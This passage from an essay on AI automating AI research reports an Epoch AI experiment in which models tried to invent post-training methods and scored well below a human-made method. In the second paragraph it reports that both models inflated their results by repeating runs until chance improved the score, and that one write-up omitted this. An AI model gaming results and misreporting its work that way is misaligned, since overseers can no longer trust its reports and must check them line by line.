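How large the advantage becomes depends on how much research AI can do alone, and so far it does poorly. In an October 2026 experiment, Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training method. Epoch compared the results with SDPO, a recent method invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO or had internet access. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% if one ignores how much it slowed training, and that Fable 5's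 method brought no improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Sol's write-up did not mention this. People would have to check such work line by line, which would use up some of the time it saves. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar weakness in another experiment, where two agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards.

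These results don't contradict METR's. Epoch AI tested models working alone on one problem with a small budget, whereas Anthropic's researchers choose the problems, check the answers and have far more computing power.

The experiment also tested whether models could copy a known method. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 are new enough to have learned about SDPO in training, and both showed signs of remembering it. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper. None of the three matched the published result, and Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as is coming up with them. A follower that learns a leader's method therefore can't yet leave the rest of the work to an AI model, and still needs skilled people and enough chips for their failed attempts.
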